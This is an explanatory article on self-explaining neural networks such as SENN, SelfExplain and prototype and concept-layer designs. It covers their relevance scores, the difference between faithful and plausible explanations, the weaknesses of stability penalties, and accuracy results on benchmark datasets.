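# Self-explaining neural networks with concept and prototype layers: relevance scores, influential training examples and the limits of their transparency

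## What it means for a neural network to explain itself

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A self-explaining neural network is one trained to output an explanation with each prediction. The explanation is usually a short list of words, image parts or named attributes, each with a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Sometimes it also includes training examples that resemble the input. Researchers also call such networks self-interpretable, inherently interpretable or interpretable by design.

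*SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One reviewer calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still finds it "kind of heart warming". The classifier labels the sentence "positive". It also returns the phrases in the sentence with the highest relevance scores, "corny, schmaltzy, of heart", and two phrases from the training data, "successfully blended satire" and "spell binding fun".

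The label is defensible, but the list is odd because words of complaint rank highest among the reasons for a favourable verdict. The network may have relied on them because its training data included many affectionate reviews of corny films, or the scores may measure something other than what determined the label. The display cannot show which explanation is correct, and every design of this kind leaves the same doubt about whether the network used the reasons displayed.

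### From a sentence to a label

A text classifier works in two stages. The encoder, which is by far the larger part, turns each word into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) and recombines these vectors layer after layer until a single vector stands for the whole sentence. The output head then multiplies each number in that vector by a learned weight for "positive" and adds up the products. It does the same with another set of weights for "negative". The two sums are raw scores, or logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

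p(k) = exp(v_k) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

where v_k is the logit for label k. If "positive" has a logit of 1.5 and "negative" a logit of 0, the probability of "positive" is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1), or about 82%.

Anyone with access to the network can check every step of this arithmetic, but it doesn't amount to a reason, because the numbers in the sentence vector have no assigned meaning. Knowing that the 212th number was large and had a large weight tells us nothing about the film. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and any way of spreading information across the vector will do if the labels come out right. The network may spread one pattern across many numbers and use each number in many patterns. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in image networks, whose filters (small pattern detectors) often respond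 to a mixture of patterns and to several classes of object.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

Post-hoc explanation leaves the network unchanged and computes an explanation after training. A common method uses the gradient of the output to rank the parts of the input by how fast the output would change if each part changed slightly. Other methods delete words and record the effect, or fit a simpler model that imitates the network. The alternative is to constrain the network before training so that its own structure yields the explanation.

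*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for building explanations into a model. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. A user who knows that the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time still doesn't know which cases to distrust. Matching outputs also doesn't show that the explanation describes the model's computation. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation that used a rule about race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and wrongly imply that the model applied that rule.

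Other researchers add that post-hoc explanations can be inconsistent and unstable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, point out that it may be easy to produce several conflicting but convincing explanations of one classification, none of them correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, added slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. This evidence is only suggestive, because treating the change as a fault assumes that a network which gives nearly the same output for nearly the same input must have computed it in the same way.

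The case for post-hoc explanation is largely practical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola grant that it may be the only option for a network that is already trained. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) observe that most companies use ready-made general-purpose networks and lack the expertise to design their own, so a method that works on any network is more useful to them than a special architecture. Post-hoc methods can also explain the whole network, whereas built-in methods often constrain only one part of it.

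Rudin calls the older claim that the constraint generally reduces accuracy a myth, and Li and colleagues provide limited evidence for her view. Their self-explaining network correctly classified 99.22% of handwritten test digits, compared with 99.24% and 99.23% for two similar networks without the explanatory layer. But digits are easy to classify, so this result may not carry over to harder tasks.

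An explanation built into a model isn't necessarily true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, which takes a weighted sum of internal vectors, one for each word. Researchers read the weights as the importance of the words. But as Madsen and colleagues explain, a lower layer in the classic models mixes information between positions before the weighting happens. A large weight on the vector at "warming" may therefore reflect information carried over from "corny".

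### The common plan

Most self-explaining networks insert a concept layer between the encoder and the output head. A concept is a unit of meaning that a person can recognise, such as "striped wing" or "very charming", tied to a variable in the network. In the notation of Ji and colleagues the prediction is f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concept values and f maps those values to the label. If f is linear, the logit is a sum with one term for each concept. The logit of 1.5 from the earlier example might then break down as follows (the figures are invented):

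| Concept | Value | Weight for "positive" | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart-warming | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| predictable | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| set in winter | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept's value indicates whether it is present, and its contribution measures how much it affected the output. In the film example, the winter setting has a high value but contributes nothing. The contribution is the simplest kind of relevance score. Other designs compute relevance differently, and in the self-explaining networks (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, even the weights change from one input to the next.

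A network may also report which training examples the case resembles, usually ranking them by how close their vectors lie to that of the new input. Some designs use such comparisons as their concepts. Li and colleagues store a set of prototypes, vectors that training pulls close to encoded training examples, and compute the squared distance from each new input to every prototype. The network then classifies an image as a "3" because it lies close to a prototype "3", while an ambiguous digit may lie close to both a prototype "4" and a prototype "9". Resemblance does not establish influence in the strict sense, which requires that removing the example from training would have changed the prediction.

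### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between plausibility and faithfulness, two qualities of explanations that readers tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the prediction.

Suppose that nearly all the positive reviews in a training set end with an exclamation mark, and a classifier learns to rely on that mark alone. It labels "A heart-warming film!" as positive. An explanation that highlights "heart-warming" is plausible but unfaithful, since deleting the word does not change the label. One that highlights the exclamation mark looks absurd but is faithful, since deleting the mark flips the label. The list headed by "corny, schmaltzy" is also implausible as a set of reasons for praise, but that does not settle whether it is faithful.

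Asking people to rate explanations can't establish faithfulness, because if the raters knew how the network had reached its answer, they wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting errors, although every highlight misstates what the classifier relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge takes it as the real reason for a prediction about a defendant.

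Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, most often by deleting what the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. A known flaw of this method is that a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing words were important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, covers both points in its definition: an explanation is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under an intervention (a manual change to an input or a concept value), and if training has prepared the network for such interventions.

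No single test of faithfulness is generally accepted. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. This approach seems sensible, but it makes an unqualified claim that a product's explanations are "faithful" nearly meaningless.

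### On the prediction path and beside it

One question about faithfulness is whether the network computes its prediction from the explanation or computes the two separately from the same internal vector. A reader can answer this definitively from the design's formulas, without running an experiment.

In the invented table, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction, because the output head receives only the three concept values. Setting "heart-warming" to zero lowers the logit by exactly 2.7, from 1.5 to −1.2, and the probability of "positive" from 82% to 23%. The score predicted this change because it was a term in the sum. SENN's explanations are also part of the computation, since its prediction combines the products of concept values and relevance scores. Guide Labs makes a version of this property the first of five conditions for calling a model inherently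 interpretable.

In SelfExplain, the source of the film-review example, the sentence vector instead goes straight to the output head, which predicts the label. The layer that scores phrases and the layer that retrieves training phrases both sit outside that route, so deleting them after training would leave every label unchanged. They do affect training, because their errors are added to the loss and so help shape the encoder. They may also predict the same label as the output head nearly every time. But Rudin's imitation of the rearrest model also agreed with that model's labels, and such agreement doesn't show that the reasons match.

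A network's explanation can include both parts that the network uses to make its prediction and parts that it doesn't. In the digit network of Li and colleagues, the output head weighs the distances to the prototypes to reach the label, so the distances are part of the classification. The pictures of the prototypes that users see come from a decoder, a separate component that turns vectors back into images and plays no part in the classification.

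Madsen and colleagues also count chatbots as self-explaining when they write out their reasons. The same parameters produce the answer and the reasons, but nothing in the architecture makes the answer depend on an explanation written after it. Madsen and colleagues add that such models learn to explain from examples of what people think an explanation should look like, and people cannot see how the model works.

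Even a concept on the path to the label may not fully explain it. The variable named "heart-warming" may carry other information that also affects the label, in which case the number is right but the name describes only part of what the variable carries. The table also doesn't show how the encoder arrived at 0.9.

### From linear models to language models

The ancestors of these designs are statistical models simple enough to read directly. In linear regression each input has one fixed weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, trace the step from there to generalised additive models, which replace each weight with a curve but keep the sum, so that a reader can still plot the effect of every input separately. Prototype classifiers come from another tradition, case-based reasoning, which decides a new case by its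 likeness to old ones. What both lacked was a way to learn their own features from raw images or text, and the neural designs since 2017 supply it:

- Li and colleagues' prototype network (2017) classifies an image by its distances to learned prototypes.
- SENN (2018) keeps the weighted sum of a linear model but lets a network choose the weights afresh for each input.
- ProtoPNet (2019), by Chen and colleagues, compares parts of an image with stored patches of training images.
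- Concept bottleneck models (2020), by Koh and colleagues, first predict attributes that people have named and then predict the label from those attributes.
- SelfExplain (2021) adds phrase scores and retrieved training phrases to a text classifier.
- Steerling-8B (2026) places a concept layer inside a language model with eight billion parameters.

Guide Labs announced *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first inherently interpretable language model. Whether it was first depends on the definition, since the survey by Ji and colleagues lists CB-LLM, an earlier design that combines a concept bottleneck with a language model.

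## Concepts weighted by relevance scores that change with the input

SENN, the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, starts from the weighted sum of linear regression:

f(x) = θ_0 + θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_n x_n

A model of house prices might add 2,000 euros for every square metre of floor. Anyone can read such a model, because each input is a measurement, each weight gives that input's effect on the price, and no term depends on another. But the fixed weights make it inaccurate, since a square metre costs more in a city centre than in a village. SENN makes the formula more flexible in three steps that are meant to keep it readable.

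The first step lets the weights vary with the input. A neural network, called the relevance network, takes in the whole input and outputs a weight θ_i(x) for each part of it. Floor area can then count for more in the city. Marcinkevičs and Vogt point out that statisticians already had such models, called varying-coefficient models. But using a neural network to set the weights can make the model unreadable. The network could compute any answer F(x) by opaque means, then output F(x)/x_1 as the weight on floor area and zero for everything else. The weighted sum would equal F(x), and floor area would appear to be the only reason for every price. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network.

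The next step replaces raw inputs with concepts, because a single pixel means little to a person. A concept encoder h turns the input into k concept values, and the prediction becomes

f(x) = θ_1(x) h_1(x) + … + θ_k(x) h_k(x)

The last step replaces the sum with a more general function g, the aggregator, although the experiments all use a plain sum.

Suppose an image has concept values h = (0.8, 0.5) and the relevance network outputs θ = (2, −1) for it. The concepts contribute 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, which sum to a logit of 1.1. The explanation consists of the pairs (0.8, 2) and (0.5, −1). With several classes, the relevance network outputs a separate set of scores for each class.

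SENN's relevance score is the weight θ_i, so it doesn't show by itself how much a concept contributed. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues, 2020), a student replication at the University of Amsterdam, warns against interpreting the score on its own. For example, a concept with a positive score of 2 but a value of −0.8 would lower the logit by 1.6.

### Five conditions

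Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model self-explaining if it has the form g(θ_1(x)h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x)) and meets five conditions:

- **P1.** The aggregator g is monotone and additively separable, so concepts do not multiply or otherwise modify one another inside it.
- **P2.** Raising any product θ_i(x)h_i(x) never lowers the output.
- **P3.** The relevance scores are stable relative to the concepts. For every input x_0 there are a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x_0)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x_0)‖ for all x within δ of x_0.
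- **P4.** Each h_i(x) is an interpretable representation of the input.
- **P5.** The number of concepts k is small.

A plain sum satisfies P1 and P2 automatically. P4 and P5 depend on the application, and no formula enforces them. P3 is meant to make the model behave like a linear one near each input, but it sets no common limit on how fast the scores change, because L can be as large as necessary and can differ between inputs. P3 does clearly rule out a score that changes while the concept values stay the same.

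### Training and naming the concepts

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

L_y is the ordinary classification error for the correct label y. L_θ is the stability penalty, which stands in for P3. L_h is the reconstruction error. A decoder rebuilds the input x from the concept values alone, and L_h grows with the difference between x and the rebuilt version x̂. A sparsity term accompanies the reconstruction error and pushes most concept values towards zero. The constants λ and ξ weight the additional terms.

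Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. Reconstruction is meant to make them preserve the relevant information, and sparsity is meant to make them few and distinct. People name each concept afterwards by looking at the training examples that give it its highest values. In a digit classifier with five concepts, the top examples for one concept were mostly 7s with a diagonal stroke, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola read it as "diagonal stroke". Another concept's top examples were largely stylised 2s. They also used the explanation to diagnose an error in a classifier of small photographs, which had labelled a deer as a ship, apparently because a concept associated with blue backgrounds counted against "deer".

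Naming a concept from its top examples is unreliable. Elbaghdadi and colleagues call the choice of top examples arbitrary, since the examples with the lowest values describe the concept just as legitimately and might suggest another name. Top examples also show only one end of the scale. A concept that responds most strongly to diagonal strokes may respond at half strength to something unrelated, and most images fall in that middle range. Sparsity doesn't prevent a concept from mixing properties, and Elbaghdadi and colleagues note that one concept may encode both the thickness and the roundness of a digit.

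### What the stability penalty measures

The penalty needs one piece of notation. The Jacobian J_h(x) is a table of the rates at which each concept value changes as each number in the input changes, and J_θ(x) is the same table for the relevance scores. If the scores were constant around x, the gradient of the output would be J_h(x)ᵀθ(x). The penalty is the distance between the actual gradient and this ideal:

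L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − J_h(x)ᵀθ(x)‖

For a plain sum, the product rule splits the actual gradient into two parts, one from the changing concepts and one from the changing scores:

∇f(x) = J_h(x)ᵀθ(x) + J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)

Subtracting the ideal gradient leaves

L_θ = ‖J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)‖

The penalty therefore measures how fast the output changes as a result of changes in the relevance scores. It doesn't measure how fast the scores change, so score changes whose effects cancel out in the sum are not penalized.

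Take a group of neighbouring images that all have the concept values h = (1, 1), and let the scores be θ = (1 + t, 1 − t), where t is the brightness of some corner of the image. The output is (1 + t) + (1 − t) = 2 for every t. As t rises, one score increases at rate 1 and the other at rate −1, so the penalty is |1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)| = 0, multiplied by the rate at which t itself changes. The explanation, however, changes completely:

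| t | Contribution of concept 1 | Contribution of concept 2 | Output | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

At t = 0 the two concepts support the prediction equally, and at t = 3 the second concept counts against it. P3 excludes this case because it requires the scores to stay the same when the concept values do, but the penalty used in training allows it. This difference between P3 and the penalty disappears when the concepts are the raw inputs, because J_h is then the identity matrix and a penalty of zero forces the scores to equal the gradient of the output.

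A more serious failure would be an encoder that outputs h = (1, 1) for every image. The prediction would be θ_1(x) + θ_2(x), so the relevance network would do all the classifying and the concepts would carry no information. Under P3, the scores could not change around any input, so they would be constant across any connected region of inputs, and the model would give every image in that region the same output. The penalty is much weaker than P3. With constant concepts, J_h is zero and L_θ reduces to ‖∇f(x)‖, which only penalizes changes in the output around the training examples. A network can be flat there, change steeply in between, and still classify well.

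The reconstruction error discourages constant concepts, because no decoder can rebuild different images from identical values. But an encoder that keeps enough detail to rebuild the image may still leave most of the classification to the relevance network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that they rely mainly on θ for SENN's modelling capacity, and in their photograph classifier the concept encoder has two convolutional layers (layers of small pattern detectors) while the relevance network has five. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that computing θ with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability". The formula shows exactly how the scores and concept values combine, but not why a score is 2 rather than −1.

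### What the experiments measured

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked whether the constraints reduced accuracy. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes; and COMPAS, a dataset of defendants labelled with risk scores from a private company's algorithm.

| Dataset | SENN's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% to 99.11% | 99.11% with no stability penalty, 98.7% with the strongest |
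| COMPAS | 82.02% | 78.54% for logistic regression |
| CIFAR10 | 78.56% | described as on par for networks of this size, without a figure |

These results show that SENN can work on easy tasks, and the NeurIPS reviewers asked for harder ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cleaned the COMPAS data before testing by removing cases whose label contradicted a strong majority of otherwise identical cases. They also describe SENN's accuracy as competitive on several smaller tabular datasets from UCI, a public benchmark archive, but give no numbers.

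The faithfulness test measured the correlation between the features' relevance scores and the drop in predicted probability when each feature was removed. The comparison included two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and SHAP estimates each feature's average effect when added to different combinations of the others. The datasets included medical records on heart disease and diabetes. The paper reports the results only as plots, without exact correlations.

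The test is also partly circular for SENN. Removing a concept meant setting its coefficient θ_i to zero, which must lower the logit by exactly the concept's contribution. In the worked example, removing the first concept takes the logit from 1.1 to −0.5. A harder test would alter the image until the concept disappeared and then rerun the whole network. The relevance network would receive a different image and might change the second score from −1 to 1. If the second concept value stayed at 0.5, the logit would then be 0.5 instead of −0.5. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola didn't measure how often their removals predict the result of such a change.

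To measure stability, they searched around each input x for a neighbour x′ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A low maximum means the scores change little relative to the concepts. For post-hoc methods, the numerator uses the method's own scores and the denominator uses the raw inputs. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than every other method in the plots. A poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gives figures for a single image of a 7 with slight noise added: 0.01 for SENN, 6.23 for LIME, and between 0.91 and 1.66 for five other methods.

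The comparison works against SENN in one respect, because SENN's formula allows an efficient gradient search for the worst neighbour, while the search was limited to 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for the other methods. The true worst cases for those methods may therefore be worse than reported. The ratios are also hard to compare because scores for a handful of concepts and scores for hundreds of pixels have different scales. Concept values are half of SENN's explanation, but they appear only in the ratio's denominator, so larger jumps in these values make the explanation seem more stable.

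Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used COMPAS data to compare explanations for two people whose records differed only in whether they were marked as African American. The explanations were consistent when the model was trained with the stability penalty, and less so without it. But the relevance network also receives the race marker, and could use it to change the weight on prior offences while keeping the marker's own score small. The penalty has limited control over this because it is based on gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes, while the marker jumps from 0 to 1.

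None of these experiments asked users whether they understood the concepts, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged that question from examples.

### An attack through the concept values

The missing half of the stability measure soon proved to be a weakness. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image that would alter its explanation but not its label. They adjusted the pixels of a 9 until its concept values approached those of a 2, penalising any change of label during the search.

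The altered image still looked like a 9 and the network still labelled it "9", but its concept values were close to those of a 2. Across the test set, the distance in concept values between an altered image and an image of another class was usually smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and its nearest neighbour in its own class. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a large change if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The result therefore concerns deliberate manipulation and doesn't show that ordinary noise would have the same effect.

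The relevance scores hardly changed during the attack. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to change as if the network had received a 2, and they do not explain the result. The scores still produced the label "9" from concept values close to those of a 2, possibly because the relevance network had identified the 9 independently of the concepts. If so, much of the evidence for the label lay outside the displayed concepts, which is a mild version of the failure with constant concepts.

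P3 does not protect against this, because it limits changes in θ but not in h. Zheng and colleagues show this with a similar attack on Li and colleagues' prototype network, which satisfies P3 perfectly because its output weights never change. They propose also requiring the concept values to be stable relative to the input, or training the concept encoder on attacked images.

### Replications and later versions

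Elbaghdadi and colleagues rewrote SENN from scratch because the public code appeared to contain a major bug. Their version reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the original figures. However, a stronger stability penalty reduced accuracy considerably more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported, and examples whose explanations made sense were hard to find and unrepresentative of the rest. The study was a student project and relied on the team's own judgement of the explanations, but it is some of the most direct evidence available on whether the concepts mean anything to people who didn't design the network.

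The team's remedy, DiSENN, replaces the concept encoder with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution and uses an additional penalty to encourage the concepts to vary independently. A user can then change one concept value, run the decoder, and see how the picture changes. One value might widen a digit and another might tilt it. This shows what a concept represents across its whole range, not only at its highest values. Some of the concepts still overlapped. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about another extension, uses two such autoencoders, one for style (such as the slant of the handwriting) and one for the concepts that matter to the label. It reports accuracy similar to SENN's and a smoother range of concept values, but no clear improvement in keeping the concepts distinct.

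SENN's concepts are also less consistent when images are more varied. In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) measured whether images of the same class activate the same concepts. They divided the number of concepts two images share by the number present in at least one of them, so 1 means complete agreement. SENN averaged 0.81 on MNIST but only 0.21 to 0.31 on two collections of everyday objects in photographs, drawings and other styles. Two pictures of a clock may therefore receive the same label but activate largely different concepts. The explanations may still be faithful, since the network may recognise clocks in several ways, but the inconsistency makes the concepts harder to learn and use.

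Sinha and colleagues raised the agreement on the object collections to between 0.47 and 0.71, partly by training directly for similarity within each class. *C-SENN* (2022) also extends SENN with contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart. In Sinha and colleagues' model, the relevance scores account for only part of the prediction, which is a weighted mixture of two outputs. One output uses the relevance scores, and the other comes straight from the concept values through a separate small network. The second output has a weight of 0.2 on the object tasks and 0.5 on digits.

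Other successors keep the varying weights but constrain them differently. Ji and colleagues observe that several later models in the SENN framework drop its gradient constraint, and they warn that separate contribution terms don't guarantee meaningful explanations. CoDA-Nets and B-cos networks, which they place in the same family, have no separate relevance network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, so the whole network amounts to one linear map for each image. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2023) instead trains each contribution to match a Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. This ties a feature's score to how the output changes without it, which SENN's local penalty doesn't do.

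Models for tabular data often need no concept encoder, because the columns already have names. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite a study by Quinn and colleagues that applied SENNs to 25 datasets on microbes and found benefits in explanations tailored to each case. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work with a network that generates the weights of a linear model for each row, and adds a training term for local fidelity. For text, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) addresses the naming problem during training. It scores how comprehensible each discovered concept is and fine-tunes the classifier so that the most influential concepts become the easiest to understand. The scoring is automated, using a method adapted from research on neurons in language models.

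The meaning of stability has also changed. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses SENN's sum to explain how a program trained by trial and error allocates network resources, but its stability ratio has the change in the output f(x) in the numerator, where Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have the change in the scores. In the (1 + t, 1 − t) example, the output never changes, so the 2025 ratio would not reflect the shift in the explanation.

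### Adding concepts to an existing image network

SENN needs both a concept encoder and a relevance network, which becomes computationally demanding for large images. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) attaches a lighter concept module to a standard image classifier ("ante-hoc" means that the explanation is part of training). The original classifier, or backbone, remains intact. Its encoder produces an internal vector, and its output head predicts the label. The same vector also goes to a single-layer concept encoder. A small second classifier predicts a label from the concept values, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from them.

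The loss is the sum of the backbone's classification error, the reconstruction error and a fidelity error, which grows when the second classifier disagrees with the backbone. If people have labelled the concepts, another term can push the concept values towards those labels. Without labels, the concept values can also be used to predict how far an image has been rotated, a task that needs no human labelling. The decoder is needed only during training. The system needs about 60% of SENN's storage and training time.

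Sarkar and colleagues tested the framework on CIFAR10, on the far larger ImageNet collection, and on sets of animal (AwA2) and bird (CUB-200) photographs. These are their results without concept labels:

| Dataset | SENN's accuracy | Backbone's accuracy | Accuracy from concepts alone | Agreement between concepts and backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 84.50% | 91.68% | 90.86% | 99.11% |
| ImageNet | 58.55% | 65.09% | 59.73% | 90.22% |
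| AwA2 | 76.41% | 81.04% | 79.29% | 97.84% |
| CUB-200 | 58.81% | 63.05% | 61.49% | 97.52% |

The headline accuracy is the backbone's, and the backbone does not need the concepts to predict the label, just as SelfExplain does not need its explanation. SENN must use its concepts, so it is fairer to compare accuracy from concepts alone. On that measure, the advantage over SENN on ImageNet shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 1.2, or to 0.2 by another figure in the same paper.

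On ImageNet, the label predicted from the concepts also differs from the backbone's label for about one image in ten. For those images, the concepts can't explain the label the user receives.

Sarkar and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the accuracy from concepts alone, which measures how much the concepts reveal about the correct label. Their intervention test, which sets the strongest concepts to zero and predicts the label from the rest, has a similar limitation. On CIFAR10, accuracy falls to 43.19%, compared with 66.57% for SENN under the same test, and they interpret the larger fall as better explanation. The fall shows that the second classifier relies on those concepts, but the test does not involve the backbone, and changing the concept values would not affect the backbone's prediction.

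The concepts look more orderly than SENN's. On ImageNet, one concept had top examples from tigers, cheetahs and domestic cats, whereas several of SENN's concepts seemed to respond to round objects. When Sarkar and colleagues trained without the decoder, the top examples had no visible common property. On CIFAR10, though, most concepts corresponded to a single class, so one concept's top examples were mostly cats and another's were mostly frogs. Attributing the label "cat" to a cat concept gives the user little information beyond the label.

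## Phrase scores and retrieved training phrases in a text classifier

SENN learns its concepts during training, and people then have to guess what each one means. In text, a phrase such as "very charming" already has a meaning that people recognise, so SelfExplain, the classifier that Rajagopal and colleagues built in 2021, uses phrases as its concepts. It provides two lists of phrases with each prediction. A local layer scores the phrases in the input, and a global layer retrieves phrases from the training data.

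### One review through the network

A parser, a separate program that works out grammatical structure, splits the review "it's a very charming and often affecting journey" into nested phrases. These include "very charming", "often affecting" and a longer phrase that contains both.

The encoder then turns each word into a vector. Rajagopal and colleagues tried two encoders, RoBERTa and XLNet, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. The vector for phrase j is the average of the vectors h_1 to h_n of its n words:

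u_j = (h_1 + … + h_n) / n

The sentence as a whole has a separate vector, u_S, which the encoder computes at a special marker added to the text. The output head predicts the label from u_S alone:

l_Y = softmax(W_y g(u_S) + b_y)

Here W_y and b_y are learned weights and offsets, and g replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, l_Y, contains a probability for each label, and the network outputs the most probable label.

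The local layer compares each phrase with the sentence:

t_j = g(u_j) − g(u_S)

s_j = softmax(W_v t_j + b_v)

Rajagopal and colleagues interpret s_j as the label probabilities without phrase j. The relevance score is the drop in the probability of the predicted label c:

r_j = l_Y(c) − s_j(c)

If "positive" has a probability of 0.95 in l_Y and 0.73 in s_j, the phrase scores 0.22. In this review, "often affecting" and "very charming" scored highest.

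The global layer searches a store of all the phrases in the training sentences. It represents each stored phrase by a vector q, the average of its words' embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the encoder before any context is mixed in. It then ranks the phrases by cosine similarity to the sentence vector:

d(u_S, q) = (u_S · q) / (‖u_S‖ ‖q‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The K closest phrases form the second list, with K set to 5 or 10 in the main experiments. For the "charming journey" example, the list included "scenes of cinematic perfection that steal your heart away", "submerged" and "that extravagantly".

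The global layer also turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, but the resulting distribution is nearly flat. Since cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the closest phrase can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the most distant one. In a store of 100,000 phrases, no phrase could have a probability above about 0.007%. A user who sees only the top five phrases can't tell how close the others' probabilities are.

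### Three predictions and one label

During training, each layer also makes its own prediction of the label. The local layer takes a weighted sum of the phrases' probabilities, and the global layer classifies a weighted sum of the retrieved vectors:

l_L = Σ_j w_j s_j

l_G = softmax(W_u g(Σ_k w_k q_k) + b_u)

The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Training minimises a joint loss:

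L = L_Y + β L_L + α L_G

In the main accuracy experiments, α and β are both 0.1. Suppose the output head gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the local layer 0.80 and the global layer 0.90. The three losses are then 0.051, 0.223 and 0.105, and the joint loss is 0.051 + 0.022 + 0.011 = 0.084.

Only l_Y determines the label that the user sees. The relevance score takes l_Y as an input, so the explanation depends on the prediction but doesn't affect it.

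Rajagopal and colleagues argue that training ties both lists to the network's prediction. They take from SENN the idea that an additional loss can make a network more interpretable, and they apply it to both lists. They also measured how well the layers agree with the output head on film reviews, using the XLNet version. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6% for the local layer and 100% for the global layer. They conclude that the phrases in both lists lead to the same prediction that the network makes.

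But the layers could agree this often even if the phrases had little effect on the decision. Every t_j contains the sentence vector, so the local layer can predict the label from that vector with little use of the phrase. The global layer receives only stored phrases, but the model selects them using the sentence vector.

The paper defines the weights w_k only as real numbers, so it is also unclear how strongly the global loss shapes the encoder. If the network computes the weights from the similarities, the loss can move the sentence vector towards phrases that help predict the label. If they are independent parameters, the loss reaches the encoder only through the word embeddings, because gradients can't pass through the all-or-nothing choice of the K closest phrases.

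### Accuracy and cost

Rajagopal and colleagues compared each encoder with and without the two layers. These are the accuracies in percent, with five retrieved phrases:

| Dataset | Task | XLNet | XLNet with layers | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five grades | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
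| TREC-6 | Questions, six types | 96.6 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
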